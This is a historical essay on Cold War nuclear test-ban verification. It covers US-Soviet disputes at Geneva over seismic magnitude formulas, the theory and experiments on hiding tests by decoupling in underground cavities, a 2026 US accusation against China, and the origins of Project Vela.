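Tukey attacked the way Riznichenko had chosen which readings to discard. Removing low readings after seeing the results raises the average even if those readings are good. If readings scatter around the true magnitude with a standard deviation of 0.4, discarding the lowest third raises the average by about 0.2, as much as the whole correction to Rainier's magnitude. According to Barth, Tukey said that other statisticians would look at anyone who worked this way "in a very peculiar way". Romney insisted that the Americans had used all the data and used them properly.

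Tukey's objection was strongest against dropping Woody and Barrett, whose readings were suspect mainly because they were low. It was weaker for the shadow zone, since Riznichenko could justify excluding those stations by distance alone. But it would have been better to measure how much the shadow weakens the waves and correct for it. Riznichenko said that somebody ought to analyse the effect, and that he was leaving the stations out until then.

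#### Which magnitude?

Even perfect readings would not have produced a single magnitude. The Caltech seismologist Charles Richter had designed his original scale for local earthquakes, and extending it to distant events had produced three scales that did not quite agree. Nobody had firmly established how to convert one into another.

Riznichenko said the Americans had used the local magnitude scale when they should have used a newer, "unified" one. He added, supposedly as a joke, that a biased seismologist who wanted low magnitudes would probably make the same choice. Romney called this presentation "an incredibly complicated distortion of the magnitude scales" and said he was glad the inventors of the scale did not have to sit through it. Fedorov thought the discussion was turning into horse-trading.

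### The two formulas

The formula relating magnitude to yield depended on the choice of stations, shots and scales. The Americans defended Romney's formula, M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviets left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and proposed M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

For a 1 kt explosion, log Y is zero, so the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one gives 4.2. For 5 kt, log Y is about 0.70, so the American formula gives 3.65 + 0.70 = 4.35 and the Soviet one gives 4.2 + 0.47 = 4.67. For 20 kt, log Y is about 1.30, and the magnitudes are 4.95 and 5.07, respectively.

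The earthquake counts for 1 kt in the table come from the two delegations. The others are rough extrapolations using the tenfold rule for earthquakes.

| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Gap | Larger earthquakes per year (American) | Larger earthquakes per year (Soviet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 | 25,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 kt | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 | about 5,000 | about 1,000 |
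| 20 kt | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 | about 1,250 | about 400 |

The formulas nearly agree for an explosion the size of Blanca and cross at about 45 kt, but their different slopes make them diverge for small explosions. Ten times the yield produces waves ten times as large in the American formula but only about 4.6 times as large in the Soviet one, so the Soviet formula predicts larger waves from small explosions. Both slopes fall between those of the two rules that the Bethe panel had considered in 1958.

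The magnitude gap of 0.55 at 1 kt explains only part of the difference between 25,000 and 3,000 earthquakes. Under the tenfold rule, it makes the American count about 3.5 times the Soviet one, which would put the Soviet count at about 7,000. This is close to the 7,400 that the Soviets first proposed, but they cut their figure to 3,000 in their final report. That cut is equivalent to another 0.4 magnitude units and must have come from a different assumption about the number of earthquakes or how to measure them.

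The close match with 7,400 may be partly luck. Romney also seems to have used another formula, which Richards and Zavales give as M = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y. It gives a 1 kt explosion a magnitude of 3.9, and Romney's estimate of 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more implies about 25,000 above 3.9. If the American figure came from this calculation, even less of the gap is due to the choice of formula and more is due to the earthquake counts.

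Romney's other formula has the same slope as the Soviet one, and it fits the American magnitudes of January 1959 better than the formula the Americans defended at Geneva. It gives 4.05 for Rainier, 4.37 for Logan and 4.75 for Blanca (taken as 19 kt), against reported values of 4.06, 4.4 and 4.8. The official American formula gives 3.88, 4.35 and 4.93. Its steeper slope probably came from including very small shots such as Tamalpais. The Soviets therefore had some support for their slope in the Americans' own numbers, but less for their starting point of 4.2, which depended on their higher magnitude for Blanca.

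### What to inspect

The group's original task was to write rules for deciding which events inspectors could visit. On 3 December the Soviets offered a draft that would have counted an event as an earthquake if it happened under a densely populated area or deeper than anyone could drill. The Americans thought both provisions were political judgements, not technical ones. Their more damaging objection was that analysts following the Soviet rules would have classified Logan and Blanca as earthquakes.

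The American draft, presented on 11 December, took the opposite approach. Fedorov complained that it would leave most recorded events open to suspicion. The Americans agreed, but said that existing knowledge would not allow them to rule out more events. They listed other kinds of evidence that might one day show an event to be natural. Panofsky later told Congress that skilled seismologists could already use some of this evidence to improve their judgement. But nobody could yet say how well these methods worked, or write them down as rules for the unskilled operators likely to staff the control posts.

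Fedorov asked what kind of scientists they were if they could not solve such a problem. He wanted recommendations that diplomats could use, but the Americans refused to write any that their data did not fully support. Both positions were reasonable, because a treaty needs definite rules, but a mistaken rule for excluding earthquakes could also exclude a nuclear explosion.

The scientists agreed on a list of improvements to instruments and techniques. Albert Latter of RAND thought of one of the more significant ones during the conference and presented it at the next-to-last meeting. The scientists could not agree on the capability of the Geneva system or on criteria for inspection, so they attached three separate national statements to a short report on procedure.

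In their statement, the British scientists mostly supported the Americans but did not accept the American conclusions on magnitude or on the number of comparable earthquakes. Britain was America's ally and wanted a test ban more than the United States did, so its scientists were hardly neutral. Still, their dissent shows that scientists outside Soviet control also doubted the American figures.

### Bad faith or uncertain data?

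At the end of the conference, Fedorov attacked the Americans' scientific integrity in front of the diplomats, and Fisk called his statement "incorrect, distorted, and misleading". Ten days later Eisenhower blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" when he let the American commitment to the moratorium lapse.

Robert Gilpin, a political commentator, largely agreed with Eisenhower in his 1962 book *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*. He wrote that the Soviets had first used "specious scientific arguments" and then, when these became embarrassing, "contrived technicalities". The Soviets said the Americans had used one-sided material to undermine confidence in the control system.

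Gilpin's charge fits some disputes better than others. After the Oklahoma test, the Soviet case against the Benioff was hard to take seriously, and so were inspection rules that might have exempted the two largest explosions under discussion. The Soviet delegation also seems to have had firm orders. Jacobson and Stein infer from its behaviour that it could not accept any statement that made the Geneva system look less effective than it had in 1958. But the arguments about the shadow zone and the slope of the formula had substance. Gilpin himself wrote elsewhere in the book that the Soviet scientists were "actually no more political" than the Americans.

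Barth read the verbatim records of the meetings and found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and no instruction telling the Americans to stress disagreement. In his account, the data were uncertain enough to support both readings, and every scientist's position matched his nationality. The Americans disagreed sharply about a test ban, which Bethe supported and Latter opposed, but both men defended the American interpretation at Geneva.

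American caution was also partly political, even without orders. Fisk said that his delegation had felt obliged to be "as careful and as conservative as we could", so when the evidence was unclear, the Americans assumed that monitoring would be hard, while the Soviets assumed that it would be easy. Bethe at one point argued that scientists knew more about instruments than they had in 1958, and then that the experts of a future control commission would know no more than he and his colleagues did. Press, in *Scientific Aspects of The Nuclear Test Ban* (1960), admitted that many of the scientists were not used to having to consider politics as well as science. He put the system's limit at "somewhere between 5 and 20 kilotons", a wider and probably more honest range than either delegation had defended.

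Panofsky told Congress in April 1960 that seismologists had good counts of small earthquakes only for California and New Zealand, and had to extrapolate from these to the Soviet Union. The uncertainty in this extrapolation was larger than the whole change caused by the Hardtack II data, and he thought Americans had probably made too much of the new magnitudes. By then most of the American delegates were more worried that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

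## Could a test be hidden in an underground cavity?

Decoupling means setting off an explosion inside a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. In early 1959, theorists at RAND calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Experiments over the next seven years confirmed the effect and measured reductions by factors of between 10 and about 100. None showed that a country could prepare the cavity and fire the bomb in secret.

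### Why a cavity muffles an explosion

A bomb exploded in tightly packed rock (a "tamped" explosion) crushes the rock around it and pushes it permanently outwards, sending out the strong waves that distant stations record. In a large cavity, the same energy spreads through much more space before it reaches the walls, so it puts less pressure on them. If the pressure is low enough, the rock gives slightly and then returns to its original shape, and much less of the energy becomes seismic waves.

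The theory came out of a search for ways to cheat the Geneva system. After the Conference of Experts, Edward Teller asked scientists at Livermore and RAND how a violator might do it. He hoped to convince the President's Science Advisory Committee, which was due to visit Livermore in January 1959, that the system was unsatisfactory. None of the early ideas seemed practical. Jacobson and Stein describe some of them, including a porous container like an eggshell and an expandable one like a lung.

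Shortly before the visit, Albert Latter of RAND reconsidered hiding a test in an underground cavity, an idea Hans Bethe had dismissed at Geneva the previous summer. Latter concluded that Bethe's calculations were correct but did not apply to a cavity large enough for the rock to spring back. Teller dropped the other schemes and presented only this one. The committee, including Bethe, immediately accepted it in general terms.

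### Ten times or three hundred?

In a RAND paper dated 30 March 1959, Latter and three colleagues set out the theory that testing in an underground cavity could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of as much as 300. Lloyd Berkner's panel, which was already looking for ways to improve the Geneva system, had examined the idea earlier that month and settled on a factor of "ten or more".

Richards and Zavales call this a less pessimistic conclusion than Latter's, but the panel meant the factor of ten as a minimum. Berkner told the president's science adviser in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* (1959) that a much greater reduction was possible in principle. The panel's theoretical estimate, relative to the Rainier test, was a factor of about 700 for distant stations and about half that for nearby stations, which can record faster vibrations. Bethe and Latter both signed the report.

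The panel's evidence for a factor of ten came by accident from two of the Hardtack II shots, Evans and Tamalpais. They had about the same yield, yet the signal from Evans was ten times weaker, although nobody had tried to muffle it. The larger figures depended on theory, and the panel listed several reasons to distrust it. One was that it predicted a ground shock about 30 times weaker than bombs exploded in the open air produce. The panel called this a paradox and asked for experiments, first with chemical explosives and then with nuclear ones.

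The difference between the two factors matters a great deal for a 20 kt explosion, the size at which American scientists thought the Geneva system could still identify 90% of earthquakes. Latter, Martinelli and Teller (1959), in *A seismic scaling law for underground explosions*, reported that the amplitude of distant signals is roughly proportional to yield. On that rule:

- A signal ten times weaker would look like 20 ÷ 10 = 2 kt. The American formula, M = 3.65 + log Y, gives a magnitude of 3.95 instead of 4.95. Stations would probably detect the explosion, but analysts would have trouble telling it from an earthquake.
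- A signal 300 times weaker would look like 20 ÷ 300 = 0.067 kt, or 67 tons. The magnitude would be about 2.5, and the Geneva system would probably not notice it at all.

The Soviet formula gives similar magnitudes, about 4.1 and 2.6, but its slope is shallower, so these would correspond to ordinary explosions of only about 630 tons and 4 tons. Cutting the signal tenfold cuts the apparent yield tenfold only if signal and yield are proportional.

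### Bethe and Latter at Geneva

The American government kept Latter's paper secret until October 1959 and released it to the public only on 22 December, partly for fear of teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. Jacobson and Stein think the secrecy damaged the public debate. People who doubted the control system argued in public from the Hardtack II data, although cavities worried them much more. Nobody made the cavity argument openly, so supporters of a ban could not answer it.

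Bethe, who supported a test ban, and Latter, who opposed one, presented the theory to the Soviets in the second week of Technical Working Group II, in late 1959. Bethe called the task a "doubtful honor" and later wrote that he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because it implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale. He also had to admit that the calculations he had shown the Soviets in 1958 were "not correct", a harsher judgment than Latter's.

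Bethe thought the Russians "seemed stunned". According to Barth, Yevgeny Fedorov at first refused to discuss the theory. His colleagues then disputed the physics. Konstantin Gubkin argued that a big cavity would have essentially no effect on the signal, and Mikhail Sadovsky suggested that it might even strengthen it. Later experiments contradicted both claims. Fedorov also attacked Latter, who had written a book with Teller that was sceptical of a test ban. He asked James Fisk whether Latter had come to help end weapons testing "or to prevent that".

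Historians disagree about how the argument ended. Barth, working from the verbatim records, says the Soviets rejected the theory as speculation and an act of faith. Jacobson and Stein say that after several formal and informal meetings, the Soviets admitted the theory was valid on paper but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. Both accounts could be right if the admission came in the informal meetings.

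The demand for practical proof was reasonable, since the only experiments anyone could cite were a few small British ones. The delegates never discussed whether a country could build a large enough cavity. The Americans had commissioned an oil company to study this and brought the man in charge to Geneva for a week, but he only helped Latter and others behind the scenes.

### What the experiments found

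British scientists began testing the theory in 1959. A team from the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment fired 65 pounds of explosive in a borehole in clay, then set off a two-pound charge hung in the hollow it had made. The signal fell as predicted, according to *Operation Orpheus*, an account by Subterranea Britannica, a society that studies underground sites. Britain presented the results of its small trials at Geneva.

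A larger trial, at the Greenside mine in north-west England, came a day too late for the Working Group. On 19 December 1959 the team fired 3,010 pounds (1.4 tonnes) of explosive in a chamber, and a station 23 miles away recorded nothing. The blast wrecked the firing circuit for a smaller tamped charge needed for comparison. Then gas in old workings killed two miners, and the team could not fire the second charge until 29 April 1960. It was little more than a third of the size of the first but produced a much stronger signal. The team calculated that the chamber had weakened the first signal by a factor of 10 to 30. This figure is rough because the first explosion also blew out the sandbags sealing the tunnel, letting some of its force escape.

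The American experiment, Project Cowboy, was better controlled. In a Louisiana salt mine, scientists compared explosions in cavities with tamped explosions of the same size in the same salt. The charges ranged from 20 pounds to a ton. The first shot was on 17 December 1959, the day before the Working Group closed, and the delegates did not discuss it. In *Project Cowboy*, Adams and Allen (1960) reported that cavities reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 100, compared with a predicted 132. Even when a charge was much too large for its cavity, the signal was 20 times weaker than from a tamped explosion.

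This last result was bad news for monitors, because a cheater's cavity did not have to be ideal. In *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, RAND concluded from Cowboy that a 20 kt explosion could probably escape the Geneva system. But such an explosion would be 20,000 times as large as Cowboy's biggest charge. Cowboy's seismic data also came mainly from about four to seven kilometres away, according to *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, while the Geneva posts would usually have been hundreds of kilometres from a test.

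RAND also still regarded a decoupling factor of 300 as the best estimate, although the predicted factor for Cowboy was 132 and the measured factor was 100. The 132 is for a cavity in salt compared with a tamped explosion in salt, whereas the 300 is for a cavity in salt compared with a tamped explosion in Nevada tuff, like Rainier. After Cowboy, scientists believed that tuff gave signals about two and a half times as strong as salt did, which accounts for the gap. That belief proved wrong in December 1961, when Gnome, a 3 kt tamped explosion in salt, gave a larger signal than the 5 kt Logan shot had given in tuff. Without the supposed difference between tuff and salt, Cowboy's results support a factor of about 100 at most. Carl Romney nevertheless told Congress in March 1963 that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200.

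Only a nuclear explosion could settle the question, and the moratorium ruled that out. The United States planned six explosions, some tamped and some decoupled, under the name Project Dribble, but suspended the work after exploratory drilling for lack of money. Work resumed in September 1962 with a plan to build a cavity for a 100-ton explosion. Building the cavity was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. Richards and Zavales write that by 1965 the project had spent more than this without starting on the cavity. They probably meant 1963, the year of the congressional hearing they cite, because by 1965 the project had already made a cavity with a bomb.

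Salmon, a 5.3 kt nuclear device, exploded in a salt formation in Mississippi in 1964, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Salmon and Sterling Nuclear Test Sites, Mississippi*. On 3 December 1966 a second device, Sterling, exploded in the cavity Salmon had left. The Nuclear Museum gives its yield as 350 tons. Subterranea Britannica puts the reduction in seismic signal for nuclear explosions in cavities at a factor of 70 or more, and the figure usually given for Sterling is about 70. Sterling's signal at a distance was therefore similar to that of an explosion of about five tons outside a cavity.

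| Source of the figure | Explosion | Reduction in signal | Apparent size of a 20 kt explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND theory, 1959 | none | up to 300 times | 67 tons |
| Berkner panel, 1959 | Hardtack II shots, plus theory | 10 times or more | 2 kt or less |
| Greenside, 1959–60 | 1.4 tonnes, chemical | 10–30 times | 0.7–2 kt |
| Cowboy, 1959–60 | up to a ton, chemical | about 100 times | 200 tons |
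| Sterling, 1966 | 350 tons, nuclear | about 70 times | about 290 tons |

The last column assumes that the same reduction would apply at 20 kt, which none of these experiments tested. Sterling showed that a cavity can weaken the seismic signal from a nuclear explosion, but it was a poor model for a secret test. A tamped nuclear explosion 15 times as large had created its cavity, and a country could not make a new cavity that way under a ban without risking discovery.

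### Did studying evasion sabotage the talks?

Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend time and money on ways to get round it. They had some grounds for suspicion. Teller had started the search to discredit the control system, and Latter shared his opposition to a ban. The theory also emerged during the negotiations, and the scientists at Geneva could not suggest any way to counter it.

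But Teller's motives have no bearing on whether the decoupling theory was true. Bethe accepted it even though he wanted a ban and the theory overturned his earlier work. The British government also wanted a ban, and its scientists found that decoupling worked. If the Americans had not studied decoupling, Soviet physicists could have discovered it, and the United States might have signed a treaty with a weakness that only the Soviets knew about. Opponents in the Senate would also have been unlikely to approve a control system whose designers had refused to consider cheating.

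A fairer criticism is that American officials learned about the physics of evasion long before they learned about its practical difficulties. Latter produced his alarming estimate with only pencil and paper, and the nuclear test of his theory came almost eight years later, after the three powers had signed a treaty that did not cover underground tests. In the meantime, Teller wrote in *The Goal of Peace* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960) that it would be "quite easy" to make cavities that could hide one to 20 kt, and concluded that "there are no technical methods to police a test ban". The long struggle to prepare Dribble's cavity for just 100 tons, with no need for secrecy, suggests that making such cavities would not have been easy. In 1996, Richards and Zavales judged that decoupling was much more limited, both in its effect and in its engineering feasibility, than people had thought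 in 1963.

### The accusation against China in 2026

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and concealing it by decoupling. He also said China was preparing further tests of less than one kiloton, according to Piotrowski (2026) in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that DiNanno raised the subject immediately after mentioning President Trump's late 2025 announcement on nuclear testing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing, NPR (2026) reported.

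Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said on 17 February that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded the event, which had a magnitude of about 2.75. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) puts the station more than 450 miles (720 km) from Lop Nur, China's main test site, and gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996. Even the smallest of those tests produced waves about 140 times as large as those from the 2020 event.

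The station is part of the network run by the CTBTO, which monitors for nuclear explosions under a 1996 treaty that is not yet in force. Its head, Robert Floyd, first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day (quoted in JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026). After Yeaw's talk, he added that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the level of about 500 tons at which it can identify a nuclear explosion. CTBTO (2026) concluded that nobody could assess their cause with confidence "with this data alone". The approximate positions it gave are about 60 km apart, which would be odd for a single explosion, but positions for such weak events can be badly wrong.

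Outside experts were also uncertain. The seismologist Ben Dando told NPR that there was no strong conclusive evidence and that he could neither confirm nor deny a test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in the images either. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists three possibilities: an explosion too weak for the network to detect, an event that its analysts missed, or no event at all.

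A rough calculation shows why the signal cannot establish whether this was a nuclear test. Richards and Zavales give the formula M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. If it held at Lop Nur and for explosions this small, a magnitude of 2.75 would mean a tamped explosion of about five tons, which could be an ordinary industrial blast. With Sterling's 70-fold reduction, the same signal could come from a nuclear test of several hundred tons or more. A small earthquake could also produce it, so the weak signal is not evidence of a decoupled test.

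Floyd pointed out that the 1996 treaty provides other ways to investigate disputed claims and smaller explosions. Nobody can use them until the treaty enters into force, and nine more countries must ratify it before that happens.

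## What was Project Vela, and what was it not allowed to do?

Project Vela was the American research programme on detecting nuclear tests. It grew out of advice from Lloyd Berkner's panel in early 1959. By late 1960 its seismic part, Vela Uniform, was spending at nearly a hundred times the country's previous rate for pure seismology. Vela's scientists could buy instruments, build stations and set off chemical explosives, but they could not set off the nuclear explosions they wanted for calibration, because the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to show that such an explosion was only for research.

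### What the Berkner panel proposed

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed the panel on 28 December 1958, while officials were still deciding how to tell the Soviets about the Hardtack II data. Eight of its 14 members were geophysicists. The panel had to find ways to improve the Geneva system with existing technology and without adding manned control posts. It met for two days in January and chose four of the 13 ideas it considered, according to its first report, *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

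One was to study surface waves as well as P waves. The two kinds of surface waves are Rayleigh waves, which roll the ground up and down, and Love waves, which shake it from side to side. An explosion pushes equally in all directions and should cause little sideways motion, so strong Love waves suggest an earthquake. The panel estimated that a single station within 3,500 km could identify about 10% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 to 23 kt this way. Stations in different directions give partly independent chances of identification. If three stations were fully independent, together they would identify 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. For the Geneva system as a whole, the panel estimated that surface waves would identify 25% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more. It considered this conservative because the records came from instruments that had not been designed for the purpose.

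Arrays with more seismometers would make the P wave itself easier to read. The Geneva experts had recommended ten seismometers at each post, and the panel wanted 100 in the same three-kilometre square. If the noise at each instrument were independent, the increase would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). The panel expected a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5, presumably because instruments so close together pick up much of the same noise.

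The most ambitious proposal was to fill the gaps between control posts with unmanned stations. In earthquake regions, where the posts would stand about 1,000 km apart, the panel suggested an automatic station every 170 km, or about 35 for each manned post ((1,000 ÷ 170)² ≈ 35). A 1 kt explosion in rock like Rainier's would then produce a readable first motion at nine stations on average, compared with the five that the Western scientists at Geneva had asked for. The equipment would cost only $10,000 to $30,000 a station, but each station would need a clock, a radio, a power supply and a visit every month or two. The panel warned that remote stations would be hard to maintain and that somebody might occasionally feed them false signals.

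The last proposal was to lower seismometers several thousand feet down boreholes, away from surface noise. This might make it possible to detect signals ten times weaker, a difference of one unit of magnitude. Under the formula that the Americans later defended at Geneva, M = 3.65 + log Y, a 1 kt explosion would then be as easy to detect as a 10 kt explosion had been. Under Romney's other formula, M = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, it would be as easy to detect as an explosion of about 32 kt had been. But the experiments were unfinished, and nobody had shown that instruments would work reliably at that depth.

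In March the panel estimated how many earthquakes on land worldwide would go unidentified each year. Jacobson and Stein reproduce its figures. The improved system in the table has larger arrays and uses evidence other than first motion.

| Unidentified earthquakes per year | 5 kt and above | 10 kt and above | 20 kt and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | 20–100 | no figure | no figure |
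| Geneva system, after Hardtack II | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Improved Geneva system | 300 | 40 | 15 |

The improvements would therefore remove four-fifths of the unidentified events at 5 kt, but still leave three times as many as the experts' highest estimate. Richards and Zavales say the panel expected unmanned stations to do much better, identifying 98% of events equivalent to 1 kt. The remaining 2% would be 500 earthquakes a year under the American estimate of 25,000, but only 60 under the Soviet estimate of 3,000. The number of small earthquakes would remain uncertain until somebody built better stations and counted the earthquakes.

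The panel also wanted new instruments for 100 to 200 existing seismic stations around the world, within a year if possible, even if the United States alone had to supply them. It asked for sample networks to expose design problems early. It also suggested that inspectors at a suspicious site set up seismometers to listen for aftershocks, which would help show that the event had been a natural earthquake.

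The panel's full report, on 31 March 1959, dealt almost entirely with research. The panel thought that seismology had received less support than many other sciences and that the Soviet Union was ahead in many respects. Jacobson and Stein say it recommended about $53 million over two years. Richards and Zavales describe annual budgets of about $18 million for seismology and $12 million for chemical and nuclear explosions, or about $60 million over two years. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received only about $0.7 million a year.

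### Why the Atomic Energy Commission did not get the job

On 23 April 1959 Killian met AEC chairman John McCone and deputy defence secretary Donald Quarles. They gave the research to the Defense Department, with support from the AEC and the space agency, NASA. The consultants Richard J. Barber Associates wrote in their history of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) that putting the AEC in charge was "out of the question" because Lewis Strauss and others there bitterly opposed any restriction on testing. McCone, who had by then replaced Strauss, may have disliked a test ban less, but Jacobson and Stein say that neither he nor the AEC favoured one on its own.

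The Defense Department did not support the moratorium either, but its head of research, Herbert York, did. York later said that he and George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, had personally kept the moratorium going in 1959 and 1960, though he admitted he was perhaps boasting. He said they did it by "knocking down all the claims" that the United States had to test or that the Soviets were already testing. York controlled ARPA, a small agency that already ran advanced research on missile defence.

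The Air Force office that ran the existing detection network drafted the research proposals. On 2 September 1959 the Secretary of Defense assigned the programme to ARPA, which issued its first order for the programme, Order 102, in October. That order paid the Air Force to do research on monitoring, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). A new directive at the end of December confirmed ARPA's role, and the public announcement came on 7 May 1960.

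One reason for choosing ARPA to run Project Vela was its reputation for managing work that crossed departments. It also lacked power. One participant told the agency's historians that "by that time we had lost all of our interdepartmental clout". The historians thought the White House had to hint to ARPA and the Air Force to stop quarrelling and get on with the work.

The clearest instructions came at a meeting on 7 April 1960. General Austin Betts, then ARPA's director, described it to historians 15 years later, so the wording is from memory. Kistiakowsky said that Eisenhower personally gave Vela a high priority and wanted it to improve the ability to detect tests, "not just" to define the technical limits on detecting them. Eisenhower was particularly interested in unmanned stations. The State Department added that he wanted an open programme whose results the Soviets could see.

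The White House understandably thought this instruction was necessary. The two main American findings since the Geneva conference, the Hardtack II magnitudes and decoupling, had both made monitoring look harder, and opponents of a ban had used them to argue against it. A research programme could easily have kept measuring the Geneva system's weaknesses without fixing any. The instruction still allowed Vela to study evasion, and decoupling experiments remained part of its plans.

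### Seven tasks and $66 million

The agency history lists seven initial tasks:

1. Create a worldwide network of standardised seismograph stations by giving existing stations better equipment.
2. Carry out research on detecting underground tests.
3. Build and improve stations of the kind that the Geneva experts had recommended, about which American scientists now had considerable doubts.
4. Set off nuclear and chemical explosions underground to learn more about their seismic signals.
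5. Set up a centre to collect, analyse and distribute seismic data.
6. Do whatever research the negotiators in Geneva needed at short notice.
7. Study techniques for on-site inspection.

The worldwide network was for research and would not have policed a treaty, since nobody had agreed to use it for that. Most of the tasks later became part of Vela Uniform. ARPA soon added satellites, under the name Vela Hotel, to watch for tests in space. York resisted the wilder proposals, because he thought that satellites would be expensive and that nobody would really test behind the moon or the sun. (He was wrong about the satellites, which the agency history counts among Vela's great successes.)

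Vela Uniform received $10 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 1960, and then spent at a rate of about $66 million a year. In *Vela Uniform*, Bates (1961) called it the largest earth science project under way in the United States. Its goal was to improve detection markedly within two years, and it invited proposals from universities and companies at home and abroad. ARPA had already surveyed European seismologists that spring and found them willing to take part.

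Funding for academic seismology rose to more than 25 times its earlier level, not a hundred times, because the $66 million also had to pay for instruments, stations and underground explosions. Richards and Zavales say that seismology itself received roughly the $18 million a year that Berkner's panel had proposed. This fits the National Research Council's total of $202 million spent on seismology before 1970, or about $20 million a year.

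ARPA received the Vela assignment ten months into the moratorium, and the large budget began ten months after that. The project had that budget for only about fourteen months before the Soviets resumed testing.

### Why chemical explosions were not enough

Vela's main difficulty was in the fourth task. The Rainier, Logan and Blanca tests had all been in the same volcanic tuff in Nevada, so nobody knew whether the American magnitude formula would hold in granite or salt, or in Soviet rock. Nobody had set off a nuclear device in a cavity either. Hans Bethe had told the Senate in February 1959 that scientists badly needed more information, but the moratorium prevented them from getting it.

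A panel led by Wolfgang Panofsky planned 12 nuclear explosions for Vela. The panel chose 12 as a desirable number for an adequate programme, and Panofsky said its members would not have agreed on a minimum. One of the first explosions, called Lollipop, was planned for November 1960 in Nevada granite.

In a presentation that Secretary of State Christian Herter sent to McCone, the President's Science Advisory Committee concluded that a programme using only chemical explosives would contribute "a great deal" but "fall far short" of the plan, especially on decoupling (Herter, in *Letter From Herter to McCone*).

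If the Soviets and Americans could not agree on safeguards for the nuclear shots, the committee advised using only chemical explosions. It said two years of research would strengthen the technical basis for a decision, but instruments would still be unable to distinguish tests below some size from earthquakes. The government would still have to decide whether to accept that risk. The committee also thought it would be unfortunate if a programme meant to remove obstacles to a test ban led to the resumption of weapons tests.

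### "Where necessary, nuclear explosions"

The announcement of Vela on 7 May 1960 was very badly timed. On the same day, Khrushchev revealed that the Soviet Union had captured the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane shot down six days earlier. Time's *The Atom* reported that the White House statement on Vela, with its promise of "where necessary, nuclear explosions", therefore sounded deliberately provocative. Rumours spread that Eisenhower was reacting to the U-2 affair.

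Eisenhower's staff prepared an answer for 11 May. The *Briefing Paper for the President's Press Conference* (1960) said that Berkner's panel had publicly recommended the nuclear explosions in 1959, that they would have nothing to do with weapons development, and that the United States would accept arrangements to prove this. Eisenhower told reporters that, as he understood it, the Americans, British and Soviets would jointly direct any nuclear explosions.

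### The joint research talks

The same day, scientists from the three countries met in Geneva as the Seismic Research Program Advisory Group. In February the United States had proposed a treaty that would ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, with joint research to lower that limit. The Soviets had agreed in March to join the research. Frank Press led the Americans, with Carl Romney as his deputy. Mikhail Sadovsky led the Soviets and H. R. Hulme the British. The Americans had orders to avoid politics and agree to nothing that might give the Soviets a veto over Vela.

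The talks began well, and Jacobson and Stein think this conference excited the scientists more than any earlier one. Press spoke of the universal language of science. Sadovsky said the Soviets would also try to "use the political situation for the improvement of seismology in general".

The Americans described Vela in detail. It would include about 11 nuclear and chemical explosions. Four of the nuclear explosions would be smaller than 5 kt: two of 100 tons, one of 500 tons and possibly one of 2 kt. The British presented a much smaller programme. Their scientists had already tested decoupling with chemical explosives, and they suggested exchanging data and staff and agreeing on common methods.

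Yuri Riznichenko presented the Soviet programme on 14 May. Its size was hard to judge because he gave no costs or staff numbers. Soviet seismologists planned to record earthquakes and explosions from 1960 to 1963, collect data from large industrial blasts and make extensive use of models. They would equip two stations with a full set of instruments "bearing in mind" the recommendations of the Geneva experts. Riznichenko also seemed to say that the Soviet Union would carry out some nuclear explosions. Two days later Sadovsky said that it would not, and that the paper had referred to American explosions. He also said, almost apologetically, that the Soviet Union would not test decoupling, giving openly political reasons.

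After Soviet criticism during the discussions, the Americans agreed that Vela needed more temporary stations and that each should record for longer at one site.

The main argument was about small nuclear explosions. The Soviets said these looked suspicious because the United States was interested in developing small battlefield weapons, and they doubted that distant stations would record the explosions. Sadovsky wanted to solve the problem of 5 kt explosions first, because tackling much smaller ones at the same time might mean failing at both. Jacobson and Stein conclude that the Soviets could not accept experiments that might prove some explosions impossible to monitor. This seems right about decoupling, where Sadovsky's objections were political. But he also had a sensible scientific argument against the small explosions, and the Americans themselves soon began to consider dropping shots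 below 1 kt.

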